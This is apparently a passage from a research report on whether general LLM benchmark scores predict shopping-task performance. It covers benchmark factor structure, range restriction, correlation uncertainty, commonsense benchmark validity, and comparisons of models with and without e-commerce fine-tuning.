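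Zhu tested whether benchmarks of paid work measure something that other benchmarks don't. Four of the 12 benchmarks covered paid work, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and a test of customer service in banking. Zhu held out each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and a three-factor prediction explained 81%. The work benchmarks formed no separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance for counting factors. However, the average was still off by about half a standard deviation on a typical score, and the 11 predictors always included the other three work benchmarks. Holding out all four at once would have been closer to the situation of a business, which seldom has scores from related trades to predict from.

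In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores. They found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation where models and benchmarks overlap. Scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's published scores with a median error of 3.9 points, which is too large to separate two strong models three points apart.

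Epoch AI's single scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, builds the general factor in from the start. Epoch AI assigns each model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The expected score then follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models far below that level all score about zero and models far above it all score close to 100%, so a benchmark can only distinguish between models in the middle of its curve. Fitting the curves for all the benchmarks together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same tests. The correlation between Epoch AI's index and its component benchmarks ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some of that agreement is automatic because the index is calculated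 from those benchmarks. Epoch AI describes the assumption that a single number can represent capability as over-simplified.

### Where the rankings diverge

Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one in their 2023 data: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51. The number of factors is uncertain because their statistical model fitted poorly, as often happens with data from only 29 language models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one factor that explains almost 70% of the variance in a different collection of test results, and up to three factors larger than chance would produce.

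In late 2025 Epoch AI found a second component of borderline statistical significance. Benchmarks of work with software, such as simulated office jobs and operating a computer desktop, had positive weights on it, while video understanding and the hardest research mathematics had negative weights. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". For a shop that wants a model to use its order system, this difference might matter as much as a few points of general capability.

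Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, estimated one general trait from the results of 4,272 models on 56 MMLU subjects. They then compared the models' ranking on that trait with their ranking in each subject. The correlation was 0.994 for marketing and 0.984 for management, but only 0.70 for "global facts" and 0.44 for college mathematics. High-school mathematics correlated at 0.89.

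Noise may explain part of the low correlation for college mathematics. The questions were hard for the models, half of which had about 7 billion parameters, and guessing makes a ranking less reliable. The US foreign policy test has only 99 questions and correlates at 0.985, so a short test doesn't by itself produce a low correlation. About 98% of the models were community variants of a few common base models, so the sample has much less variety than its size suggests.

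In Krakauer's data, HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, correlates at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, the harder revision of MMLU. MMLU-Pro was not among the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure. Krakauer calculated correlations for any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, and a correlation of 0.04 across five models is compatible with anything from −0.87 to 0.89. Models recent enough to have an MMLU-Pro score also tend to do well on HumanEval, so their HumanEval scores vary little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The result is weak evidence that programming and knowledge are unrelated, especially since scores on HumanEval and the original MMLU both rise strongly with the general factor.

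Simulating people is of more direct interest to a shop. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, gave models questions from 20 surveys and experiments and asked them to predict what share of a group of people had chosen each answer. A score of 100 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than assuming that all answers were equally popular. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. For eight of the models, Hu and colleagues correlated the results with five general benchmarks:

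| General benchmark | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 0.94 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.86 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena, users' votes between two answers | 0.71 |
| OTIS AIME, a mock mathematics contest | 0.48 |

If this pattern held in retail, a shop that wanted to predict customers' choices would do better to look at models' scores on a knowledge test than on a mathematics contest. But with only eight models, the estimates are uncertain. The true correlation could be between about 0.7 and 0.99 for the knowledge test, where the study found 0.94, and between −0.3 and 0.9 for mathematics, where it found 0.48. A separate comparison in the same study makes the low figure for mathematics more plausible. Letting the models reason for longer, which usually helps with contest mathematics, made almost no difference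 to how well they simulated people. The score for o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0, and the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5.

### Why the scores move together

Training scale is the most obvious explanation. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, when Kearns subtracted from each score the score expected for a model of that size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, three quarters of its original value.

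Developers of the strongest models seldom publish their size, so researchers use the release date instead. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a benchmark that covers both will correlate with nearly every other benchmark. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the data are also compatible with no fall. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

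These adjustments show that the general factor reflects more than release date. They are rough, though, because removing the date trend also removes real progress. The factor could also reflect both scale and general ability, since it would rise with model size if larger training runs made models more capable across all tasks.

Krakauer also divided the models by era and found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for those from the next six months and 64% for later ones. The paper suggests that models may be becoming more specialised, but the last group has only four models and Krakauer says the change can't be confirmed statistically. Zhu's figure of 79%, based on scores from July 2026, suggests that the general factor still exists.

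Another possible cause is the format of the tests. All the MMLU subjects use the same multiple-choice format, with the same number of worked examples, so a model that copes well with the format gains in every subject at once. That may be part of the reason why the median correlation between subjects is as high as 0.92. Haznitrama and colleagues showed how much format can matter by setting the same kind of abstract puzzle in two ways, once with eight options and once with a free answer:

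| Model | Eight options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last of these three to first. When the researchers gave models puzzles of this type as pictures, the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, nearly all of them in text. The sample was only ten models, but the result suggests that text benchmarks may not help a shop predict how well a model will judge product photographs. Still, a shared format can't be the whole reason benchmark scores move together, because Epoch AI's collection mixes short answers with games, computer-aided design and changes to real code, and still has one component much larger than the rest.

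The remaining possibility is that models use one underlying ability for all these tasks, even those that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. Epoch AI calls this the "deep" explanation and contrasts it with a "contingent" one. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities, which improve together because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay for the work on each. Either explanation would produce much the same scores. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

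If the ability is deep, the next general model should be better at a retail task such as matching products to queries, even if its developer never thought about retail. If the improvement is contingent, a shop benefits only when the developer works on retail or something very close to it, and an otherwise impressive new model may be no better at the task.

Epoch AI suggests a test that could help decide between them, which is to find an unusual task that is absent from models' training data and check whether scores on it follow the general factor. Such a task is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what the training data contains. Shopping MMLU, built mostly from Amazon's internal records, comes fairly close, and its scores did follow the general ranking. This only slightly favours the deep picture, since general models were probably trained on a good deal of product text from the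 web.

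## What a correlation between benchmarks does and does not establish

The correlation of about 0.9 between scores on general benchmarks and on shopping tasks does not by itself establish that general ability transfers to shopping, or that a strong general model needs no domain training. Jin and colleagues come close to the latter conclusion when they write that well-trained general models "already excel in online shopping without domain-specific tuning". The correlation also depends on which models a study compares and on how many.

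### Choosing among strong models

A leaderboard includes very weak models that a shop has usually ruled out, and the shop's remaining candidates have similar general scores. The correlation among these candidates is lower than over the whole leaderboard, even if the relation between general and shopping scores is the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Shopping MMLU shows why a correlation across many models may not predict the order of the best ones. A linear prediction of a model's user behaviour score from its concept understanding score is typically off by about 4 points. That error is small compared with the range across all 27 models, whose behaviour scores run from 33 to 70. But the five models with the highest concept scores have behaviour scores between 60 and 70, so errors of 4 points can easily change their order.

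Let r be the correlation over all models, and let u be the standard deviation of the general scores among the candidates divided by their standard deviation among all models. The correlation among the candidates is then

r_c = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

If r = 0.9 and the candidates have a quarter of the original spread, the correlation falls to 0.225 / √0.2406 ≈ 0.46. For each correlation, the last column of the table gives the chance that, of two models, the one with the higher general score is also better at shopping. This chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π if the scores follow a normal distribution.

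| Spread of the candidates, compared with all models | Correlation | Chance that the higher-ranked of two models is better at shopping |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 65% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The figures are approximate because the formula assumes that the relation is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, and that the shop picked the candidates by general score alone.

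The same thing happens in the published scores. These are the five models with the highest concept scores:

| Model | Concepts | Rank | Behaviour | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.8 | 1 | 70.2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 75.6 | 2 | 59.8 | 5 |
| Claude 2 | 75.5 | 3 | 63.5 | 4 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 75.2 | 4 | 67.7 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 71.7 | 5 | 64.1 | 3 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 18, so the Spearman correlation among the five models is 1 − 108/120 = 0.10. Their Pearson correlation is 0.56, close to the 0.61 that the formula predicts. It is higher than the Spearman correlation because Claude 3 Sonnet is well ahead on both skills. Over all 27 models, the Pearson correlation between the two skills is 0.92. The figures for the five models were calculated for this report from Jin and colleagues' scores, and five models are too few for a reliable estimate. ChatGPT,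 Claude 2 and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct are also within 0.4 points of each other on concepts, so their order there is close to chance.

General leaderboards also separate the top models poorly. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much a ranking would change if the test used different questions of the same kind. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, 13 models share the leading group because their scores don't separate them. The two models tied for ninth could rank anywhere from fifth to twenty-first. First place also tends to go to a model that was lucky as well as good, so the winning score is usually a little too high. The largest correction was 3.9 points, on an instruction-following test where 19 of 81 models share the leading group. A business that chooses the first model on such a list over the tenth may gain nothing.

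### How many models a correlation rests on

A correlation calculated from a sample of models is only an estimate. To find its margin of error, statisticians convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

because z varies from sample to sample by about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, whatever the true correlation is. For r = 0.9 and 20 models, z is 1.47 and the 95% margin is 1.96/√17 = 0.48 either way. Converting the ends back gives an interval from 0.76 to 0.96.

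In the rough check of Shopping MMLU against MMLU scores, which covered 12 models, the correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.97. With only five models, a correlation of 0.9 would have an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Readers can't calculate an interval for the comparison with the Open LLM Leaderboard, because the number of models is unknown.

These intervals are too narrow if the models are related, because the calculation treats each model as independent evidence. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026) reports that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Models with the same base tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so a second one adds little evidence. At least eight of the 27 models in the shopping study are versions of LLaMA2.

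Short tests cause the opposite problem, because noise in the scores lowers a correlation. If R is the share of the variation in a test's scores that would reappear with new questions of the same kind, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

for the two tests. With a true correlation of 0.9, a general test almost free of noise and a shopping test whose R is 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.64. A low correlation on a small domain test is therefore weak evidence that general ability doesn't carry over.

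### Model size as a common cause

Two scores may correlate because something else drives both, and for language models the obvious candidate is size. The partial correlation measures how far two scores x and y still move together after removing what each shares with a third quantity s:

r(xy·s) = (r_xy − r_xs r_ys) / √[(1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²)]

Suppose that a general score and a shopping score correlate at 0.9, and that each also correlates at 0.9 with model size. If size were the only connection between the two scores, they would correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so size alone could account for most of the 0.9. The partial correlation, controlling for size, is (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.19 ≈ 0.47.

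The link between model size and scores is usually weaker in real data. Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language questions. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. This helps to explain why adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size by comparing two analyses. In the conventional one, the factor explained 72% of the shared variance. In the alternative, which includes size explicitly, the shared variance splits into three main factors of 41%, 36% and 14%. But the alternative also stretches the scores near the bottom and top of each scale, where an extra point is harder to get. When Kearns stretched the scores without including size, the split was almost the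 same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The stretching therefore seems to have broken up the general factor, so the case that size explains it is weaker than the thesis suggests.

For a shop that only wants to pick a model, the cause of the correlation hardly matters, because even if size drives both scores, a model with a high general score is still probably good at shopping tasks. The cause matters when a developer raises the general score without making the model bigger. Hardy and colleagues found that training after pretraining can raise a model's score on one benchmark while lowering it on another. The Qwen models that became worse at Chinese shopping questions after extra training in reasoning may be an example. A higher leaderboard score is therefore weaker evidence of better shopping performance when it comes from a new version of the same model than when it comes from a larger model.

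### A perfect correlation between inadequate models

Before domain training, the general scores of three invented models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, correlate at exactly 1 with their scores on matching products to queries, but none of the models is good enough for the shop. Training adds between 14 and 22 points to the matching scores, and the correlation is still exactly 1, as it would also be if training had added nothing.

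Measuring the value of domain training requires comparing the same model with and without it. A correlation between benchmarks compares different models, so it cannot measure that value, even with more models or a better general benchmark.

Researchers long measured progress in image recognition with ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other sets of photographs, but their scores don't carry over reliably. The ranking is enough for researchers to tell that the field is improving. But a shop that wants a model to sort product photographs needs to know how many the model will get wrong, so it has to test the model on its own photographs.

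### What a score is evidence of

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem, because they cannot observe a trait such as openness directly and have to use substitutes like questionnaires. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores support claims about what it is meant to measure. Predictive validity is narrower and concerns only how well the scores predict later performance, for example whether an entrance exam predicts grades.

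One traditional check for construct validity is that tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than they do with tests of other abilities. If Shopping MMLU correlates at about 0.9 with a leaderboard of school questions and commonsense puzzles, it may mostly measure general ability, including the ability to follow instructions about answer format. The high correlation would then partly result from what the test measures. The test may leave out the parts of a shop's work that general ability doesn't cover, or averaging may have hidden them.

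Few benchmarks come with enough evidence to settle such doubts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences, with 29 experts sharing the reading. Some of the results:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Gives some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
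| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses margins of error or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. The 16% matters most to anyone reading a ranking, because without margins of error a reader can't tell whether a lead is due to chance. The review counts shopping tasks collected from real people but set on a mock website as only partly real. Shopping MMLU would probably belong in the same middle group, because most of its questions come from real Amazon records but the model answers them one at a time, without a customer.

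Bean and colleagues also show how a test's choice of questions can mislead. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse no-calculator exams, for which examiners picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Shopping MMLU has a similar weakness because it doesn't include customers who abruptly change their minds.

### A study of commonsense benchmarks

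If general ability carries over broadly, benchmarks of everyday common sense should predict performance on other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* with 23 open models from six families (Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral), ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used four commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which were part of the old Open LLM Leaderboard; Social IQA, which covers people's intentions and reactions; and Physical IQA, which covers how objects work.

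The eight tasks to be predicted were short tests of language understanding. Gevers and Daelemans treated the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer on every test, so a model could not lose points for answering in the wrong format, as it could in the shopping study.

The analysis began with plain rank correlations. The table averages each benchmark's results over the eight tasks. Rank shift is the average number of places between a model's rank on the benchmark and its rank on a task.

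| Benchmark | Average correlation with the tasks | Average rank shift |
|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA | 0.38 | 5.7 |
| WinoGrande | 0.34 | 5.7 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Social IQA | 0.28 | 6.3 |

The benchmarks predicted the order of the 23 models on a task only slightly better than chance, under which a model would move by an average of 7.7 places between the two rankings. They were no more useful for finding the best models. On average, the top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task had about one model in common, or none.

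These correlations are low even though the sample runs from a small 2022 model to a 72-billion-parameter model from 2024, and such a wide range should raise them. But several of the tasks are very short, which makes their scores noisy and lowers the correlations. The shortest has 31 questions, so the score of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

Nearly all the strong correlations were with two tasks, False Beliefs, in which a model must identify what a character wrongly thinks is true, and TRIP, in which it must judge whether a series of physical actions makes sense. In a third task, Implicature, a model must identify what a sentence implies. Several benchmarks had significant negative correlations with Implicature when Gevers and Daelemans scored it by macro-F1. This measure averages a model's results over the different kinds of answer, so a model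 that always gives the most common answer scores poorly.

Next they calculated partial correlations that controlled for size, model family and three benchmarks without commonsense content: BLiMP (grammar), GPQA (graduate-level science) and a corrected selection of MMLU's mathematics and logic questions. None of the partial correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests, although the estimate for HellaSwag and TRIP stayed high. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks, because with 23 models and so many controls, a partial correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant even before that correction.

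Their last test is the most relevant to someone choosing a new model. They fitted a prediction to five of the families and applied it to the sixth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. One version used only size and the three control benchmarks, and the others added the commonsense scores. They judged each prediction by R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains. An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average for every model, and worse predictions give negative values. The table shows the best results with the commonsense scores included.

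| Task | What the model has to judge | Questions | R² for accuracy | R² for macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | 192 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TRIP | Whether a series of actions is plausible | 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Implicature | What a sentence implies | 121 | not positive | positive |
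| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | not positive | positive |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | positive | not used |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | negative | negative |
| SARC7 | Which kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | negative | negative |

Without the commonsense scores, R² for accuracy was −0.28 on False Beliefs and 0.04 on TRIP. The commonsense benchmarks therefore added information about unfamiliar models beyond what size and the other benchmarks provided, but did so reliably only for these two tasks. Even there, an R² of 0.48 leaves a typical error of about 0.7 standard deviations, far too large to distinguish two similar models. Gevers and Daelemans treat these results as descriptive because there were only six families to leave out.

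They suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP are predictable because, like the benchmarks, they ask which option fits a described situation. But a benchmark's subject was a poor guide to which tasks it would predict. Social IQA did not consistently predict the social tasks better than the others, and across all pairs, benchmarks and tasks on matching subjects correlated less strongly than those on different subjects. A shop therefore can't assume that a benchmark about people's intentions will show which model understands customers best.

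Gevers and Daelemans repeated the analysis with a corrected version of each benchmark, and the corrections did not make the benchmarks better predictors. Three of the corrected versions ranked the models in almost the same order as the originals. The fourth, WinoWhat, rewords the WinoGrande sentences, and its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

None of the eight tasks comes from a trade, and the newest models are from 2024, so the study provides no direct evidence about retail. It still weakens the general argument, because two of the six tests behind the shopping correlation predict results unevenly even on other language tests.

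### Ranking agents by whether their rank holds

Some researchers want leaderboards to measure predictive validity directly. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, make this proposal for agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps with software. Their own field is the maintenance of industrial equipment. They would rank an agent c by

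PV(c) = αȲ − βσ − γQ

where Ȳ is its average score on the known tasks, σ measures how much its rank moves on unfamiliar ones, and Q is the spread of its scores from task to task. An agent that comes second everywhere could therefore finish above one that comes first on the known tasks and tenth on the others. The weights α, β and γ do not have values yet.

The unfamiliar tasks would be of three kinds, each harder and further from the original than the last. The first kind would be scenarios held back from the same benchmark. The second would involve a different type of equipment, so that agents ranked on chillers, for example, would be tested on hydraulic pumps. In the third, the requests would be reworded, the machines renamed or irrelevant details added. A shop could likewise rank models on electronics, test them on clothing, and then rewrite the customers' queries.

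Patel and colleagues support the idea with a competition in which the organisers compared 149 teams' ranks on a public test with their ranks on a hidden one.

| Part of the competition | Teams compared | Rank correlation, public and hidden | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.87 |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

In the planning result, the order of the teams held up fairly well, but their average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden test, so similar rankings do not imply similar scores. The 20 public scores took only eight different values, and these ties make the ranks less precise. The execution result is too uncertain to show that the ranking failed.

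In another maintenance benchmark they cite, the pass rate on the same kind of question was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors. If performance can halve from one type of machine to another, a model's good result on a shop's electronics is weak evidence of how often it will be right about the shop's clothing.

Patel and colleagues say they have not tested their ranking, but they list the results that would refute it. One is a rank correlation of at least 0.85 between known and unfamiliar tasks in at least two of the three checks, because ordinary leaderboards would then be good enough. They also have no data linking any ranking to results in use, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

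### Drawing up a shortlist

A correlation of 0.9 is still useful for deciding which models to test. The five models with the highest concept scores on Shopping MMLU are also the five with the highest behaviour scores, though in a different order. A shop choosing a model to predict behaviour could have used the concept scores to eliminate 22 of the 27 without losing any of the best five. It would then have needed to test those five on its own task.

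Correlations also reduce the number of questions needed to test a model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* describes a method that chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, to learn as much as possible from each one. After only 16 questions, the method predicted models' scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, and 128 questions reduced the error to less than 6. However, it had learned how hard those tasks were from the results of 55 other models. A shop would first have to run many models on its own task, and a 7-point error is too large for the final choice of model.

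Google has used the approach in its own work. *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a small set of public tests into one score that estimates a model's standing on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. The estimate is quicker to get than the votes and, unlike them, is private. Among about 14 models it correlated with the Arena scores at 0.92, compared with 0.77 for MMLU. With so few models, the intervals are wide (0.76 to 0.97 and 0.40 to 0.92) and overlap a good deal. The Google team also chose the combination method that gave the highest correlation with the Arena, so the 0.92 is probably somewhat too high. They use the score to compare versions of a model quickly and to notice when fine-tuning has damaged general skills, which are sensible uses for a quick general test.

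Sometimes a company can't run the real task on every candidate model, for instance because experts would have to grade the answers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, offer a way to rank models in that situation. They feed each model a solved example, token by token, and record how highly it rated each token before seeing it. A model that can't solve the problem may still recognise the right steps. They calculate 80 measures from these records and use tasks with known results to learn how to combine them.

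One study ranked 18 models by combining several measures computed from their token probabilities. It used six tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge, each time leaving out two and predicting how the models would rank on them. The predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true one, compared with 0.54 for the best single measure and 0.36 for ranking models by how well they predict ordinary web text. Most of the improvement over the web-text ranking therefore came from combining measures. The 0.81 is a little optimistic for an entirely new model, because some of the 18 models had also helped to fit the combination. Developers of closed models often don't provide the token probabilities the method requires, and nobody has reported trying it on retail tasks.

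To make its final choice, a shop needs to test the models on its own work, with many questions if they perform similarly. If one model is right 84% of the time and another 80%, the shop needs roughly 700 questions for each before the gap exceeds what chance usually produces. It needs fewer if both models answer the same questions.

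## The same model with and without shopping data

Since 2024, university researchers and retailers have trained general models on shopping data and compared them with the originals. The models trained on shopping data usually do better on shopping tasks, but how much better depends heavily on how closely the test resembles the training.

### eCeLLM and its ten tasks

Peng, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *eCeLLM*, fine-tuned six general models on ECInstruct, their own set of 116,528 worked examples covering ten tasks and drawn from real shopping data. They trained on about 92,000 of the examples and tested on up to 1,000 others per task. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

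The table shows Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, before and after this training, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for comparison. Scores run from 0 to 100, but each task has its own measure, so the averages are only a rough guide. The last column gives the percentage by which the best eCeLLM model beat the best rival.

| Task | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after | GPT-4 Turbo | Best eCeLLM model against best rival |
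|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract an attribute's value from a listing | 36.9 | 66.2 | 49.5 | +21.2% |
| Predict how two products are related | 32.4 | 55.8 | 32.6 | +3.9% |
| Recognise the same product in two listings | 61.3 | 99.5 | 75.3 | 0.0% |
| Judge the sentiment of a review | 47.0 | 63.9 | 51.6 | +13.1% |
| Recommend a customer's next product | 16.4 | 54.2 | 38.7 | +40.1% |
| Classify how a product relates to a query | 52.9 | 69.6 | 61.1 | −1.0% |
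| Spot a substitute for what the query asks for | 30.5 | 30.5 | 19.5 | +28.8% |
| Rank products for a query | 84.2 | 87.6 | 87.5 | +0.1% |
| Judge whether a question is answerable | 58.8 | 84.6 | 64.9 | +2.5% |
| Write the answer to a question | 85.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 | −1.9% |
| Average | 50.6 | 69.6 | 56.7 | +10.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7% is an average across tasks. For each task, Peng and colleagues compared the best of their three main models with the best rival, which could be a general model, an earlier shopping model or a small model built for that task alone. Three tasks (recommending the next product, spotting substitutes and extracting attributes) account for more than four-fifths of the average. No single eCeLLM model reaches 10.7%. The one built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model beats the best rival by 8.6% on average, and the one built on Mistral-7B by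 4.5%.

Domain training raised Mistral's score by 19 points, as the two Mistral columns show. The Llama 2 model gained even more, rising from 40.2 to 71.1. The untuned models had a small advantage because their prompts contained one worked example, while the eCeLLM models' prompts had none.

Some of what the models learned depended on how the instructions were worded. When the team trained the Mistral-based model on a single wording of each instruction and then changed the wording, it scored zero on attribute extraction. Training on five wordings raised that to 62.2. The team also kept one product category out of the training for six of the tasks, and on those products the Mistral-based model's recommendation score fell from 54.2 to 28.0. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 38.7 to 19.8, so the category was probably hard for any model.

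Peng and colleagues infer that there could be "a significant gap" between general knowledge and what shopping tasks require. Their scores support this for only some tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, with no shopping data beyond what it had picked up from the web, nearly tied with the best of the three tuned models on ranking products and beat all three on writing answers.

### The same models on Shopping MMLU

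Jin and colleagues then tested three of these models on the 57 tasks of Shopping MMLU, most of which the models had not been trained on. The table compares each one with the general model it came from, a newer general model of similar size, and a model from the same family that other developers had fine-tuned on general instructions.

| Model | Concepts | Reasoning | Behaviour | Multilingual | Average |
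|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 62.0 | 46.4 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| With shopping data (eCeLLM-M) | 63.3 | 48.9 | 53.8 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Zephyr, Mistral-7B with general instructions | 61.7 | 52.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 51.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, newer | 65.3 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.4 | 58.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B-chat | 51.8 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| With shopping data (eCeLLM-L) | 61.5 | 54.8 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 57.6 |
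| Vicuna-13B, LLaMA2-13B with general instructions | 59.6 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, newer | 67.2 | 60.9 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 59.6 |
| Phi-2 | 49.3 | 42.8 | 36.4 | 32.9 | 40.4 |
| With shopping data (eCeLLM-S) | 49.4 | 39.1 | 36.3 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

Training on shopping data raised the Mistral model's score on all four skills. The gain was 12 or 13 points on behaviour and multilingual tasks but only 1 to 3 on concepts and reasoning. Jin and colleagues report a bigger gain on concepts, 7.5 points, because they compared eCeLLM-M with the original Mistral-7B base model. Peng and colleagues had built eCeLLM-M from a later version that already followed instructions.

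The versions trained on general instructions help separate the effect of the shopping content from that of extra practice at following instructions. Without any shopping training, Vicuna-13B came within about 2 points of eCeLLM-L on concepts and reasoning, but it was 5 points behind on behaviour and 10 on multilingual tasks. Zephyr beat eCeLLM-M on reasoning. The shopping content therefore seems to have helped mainly with customer behaviour, the subject of most of the training tasks. The multilingual gain is more surprising, because ECInstruct contains only English. Jin and colleagues suggest that the skill carried over from English, since several of the multilingual tasks concern customer behaviour.

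Phi-2, a model with about 3 billion parameters, gained nothing. Jin and colleagues conclude that domain fine-tuning works only on a strong base model. The fine-tuned Phi-2 had averaged 66.9 on ECInstruct's own tests, not far below the larger fine-tuned models, so it had learned the ten tasks but couldn't apply what it had learned to others. Phi-2 is only one small model, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

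On five of the six tests from the old Open LLM Leaderboard, eCeLLM-M and eCeLLM-L did worse than their base models in most cases. Jin and colleagues think this loss may explain why the tuned models didn't improve more on unfamiliar shopping tasks. The base models in this comparison are again not quite the ones eCeLLM was built on, which had already received instruction training, so some of the difference may come from that earlier training.

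The two papers reach opposite conclusions mostly because they measured different tasks. Peng and colleagues tested their models on the ten tasks they had trained them for, where even a small model can do well. Jin and colleagues used a much wider range of tasks and added general models that came out later. They say that well-trained general models already excel without domain tuning, based on comparisons such as eCeLLM-L with Qwen1.5-14B, which beat it on three of the four skills. But those two models also differ in their general training. When each tuned model is compared with the model it was built from, Jin and colleagues' own scores are higher after tuning by an average of 7.0 points for Mistral and 12.7 for Llama 2.

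### Continued pretraining at eBay

Fine-tuning on 92,000 examples gives a model little new knowledge about products. eBay used far more data to build e-Llama, continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens (Herold, Kozielski et al., 2025, *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce*). Half of the text was about shopping, mainly eBay listings and product reviews, and half was general text to preserve the models' existing knowledge.

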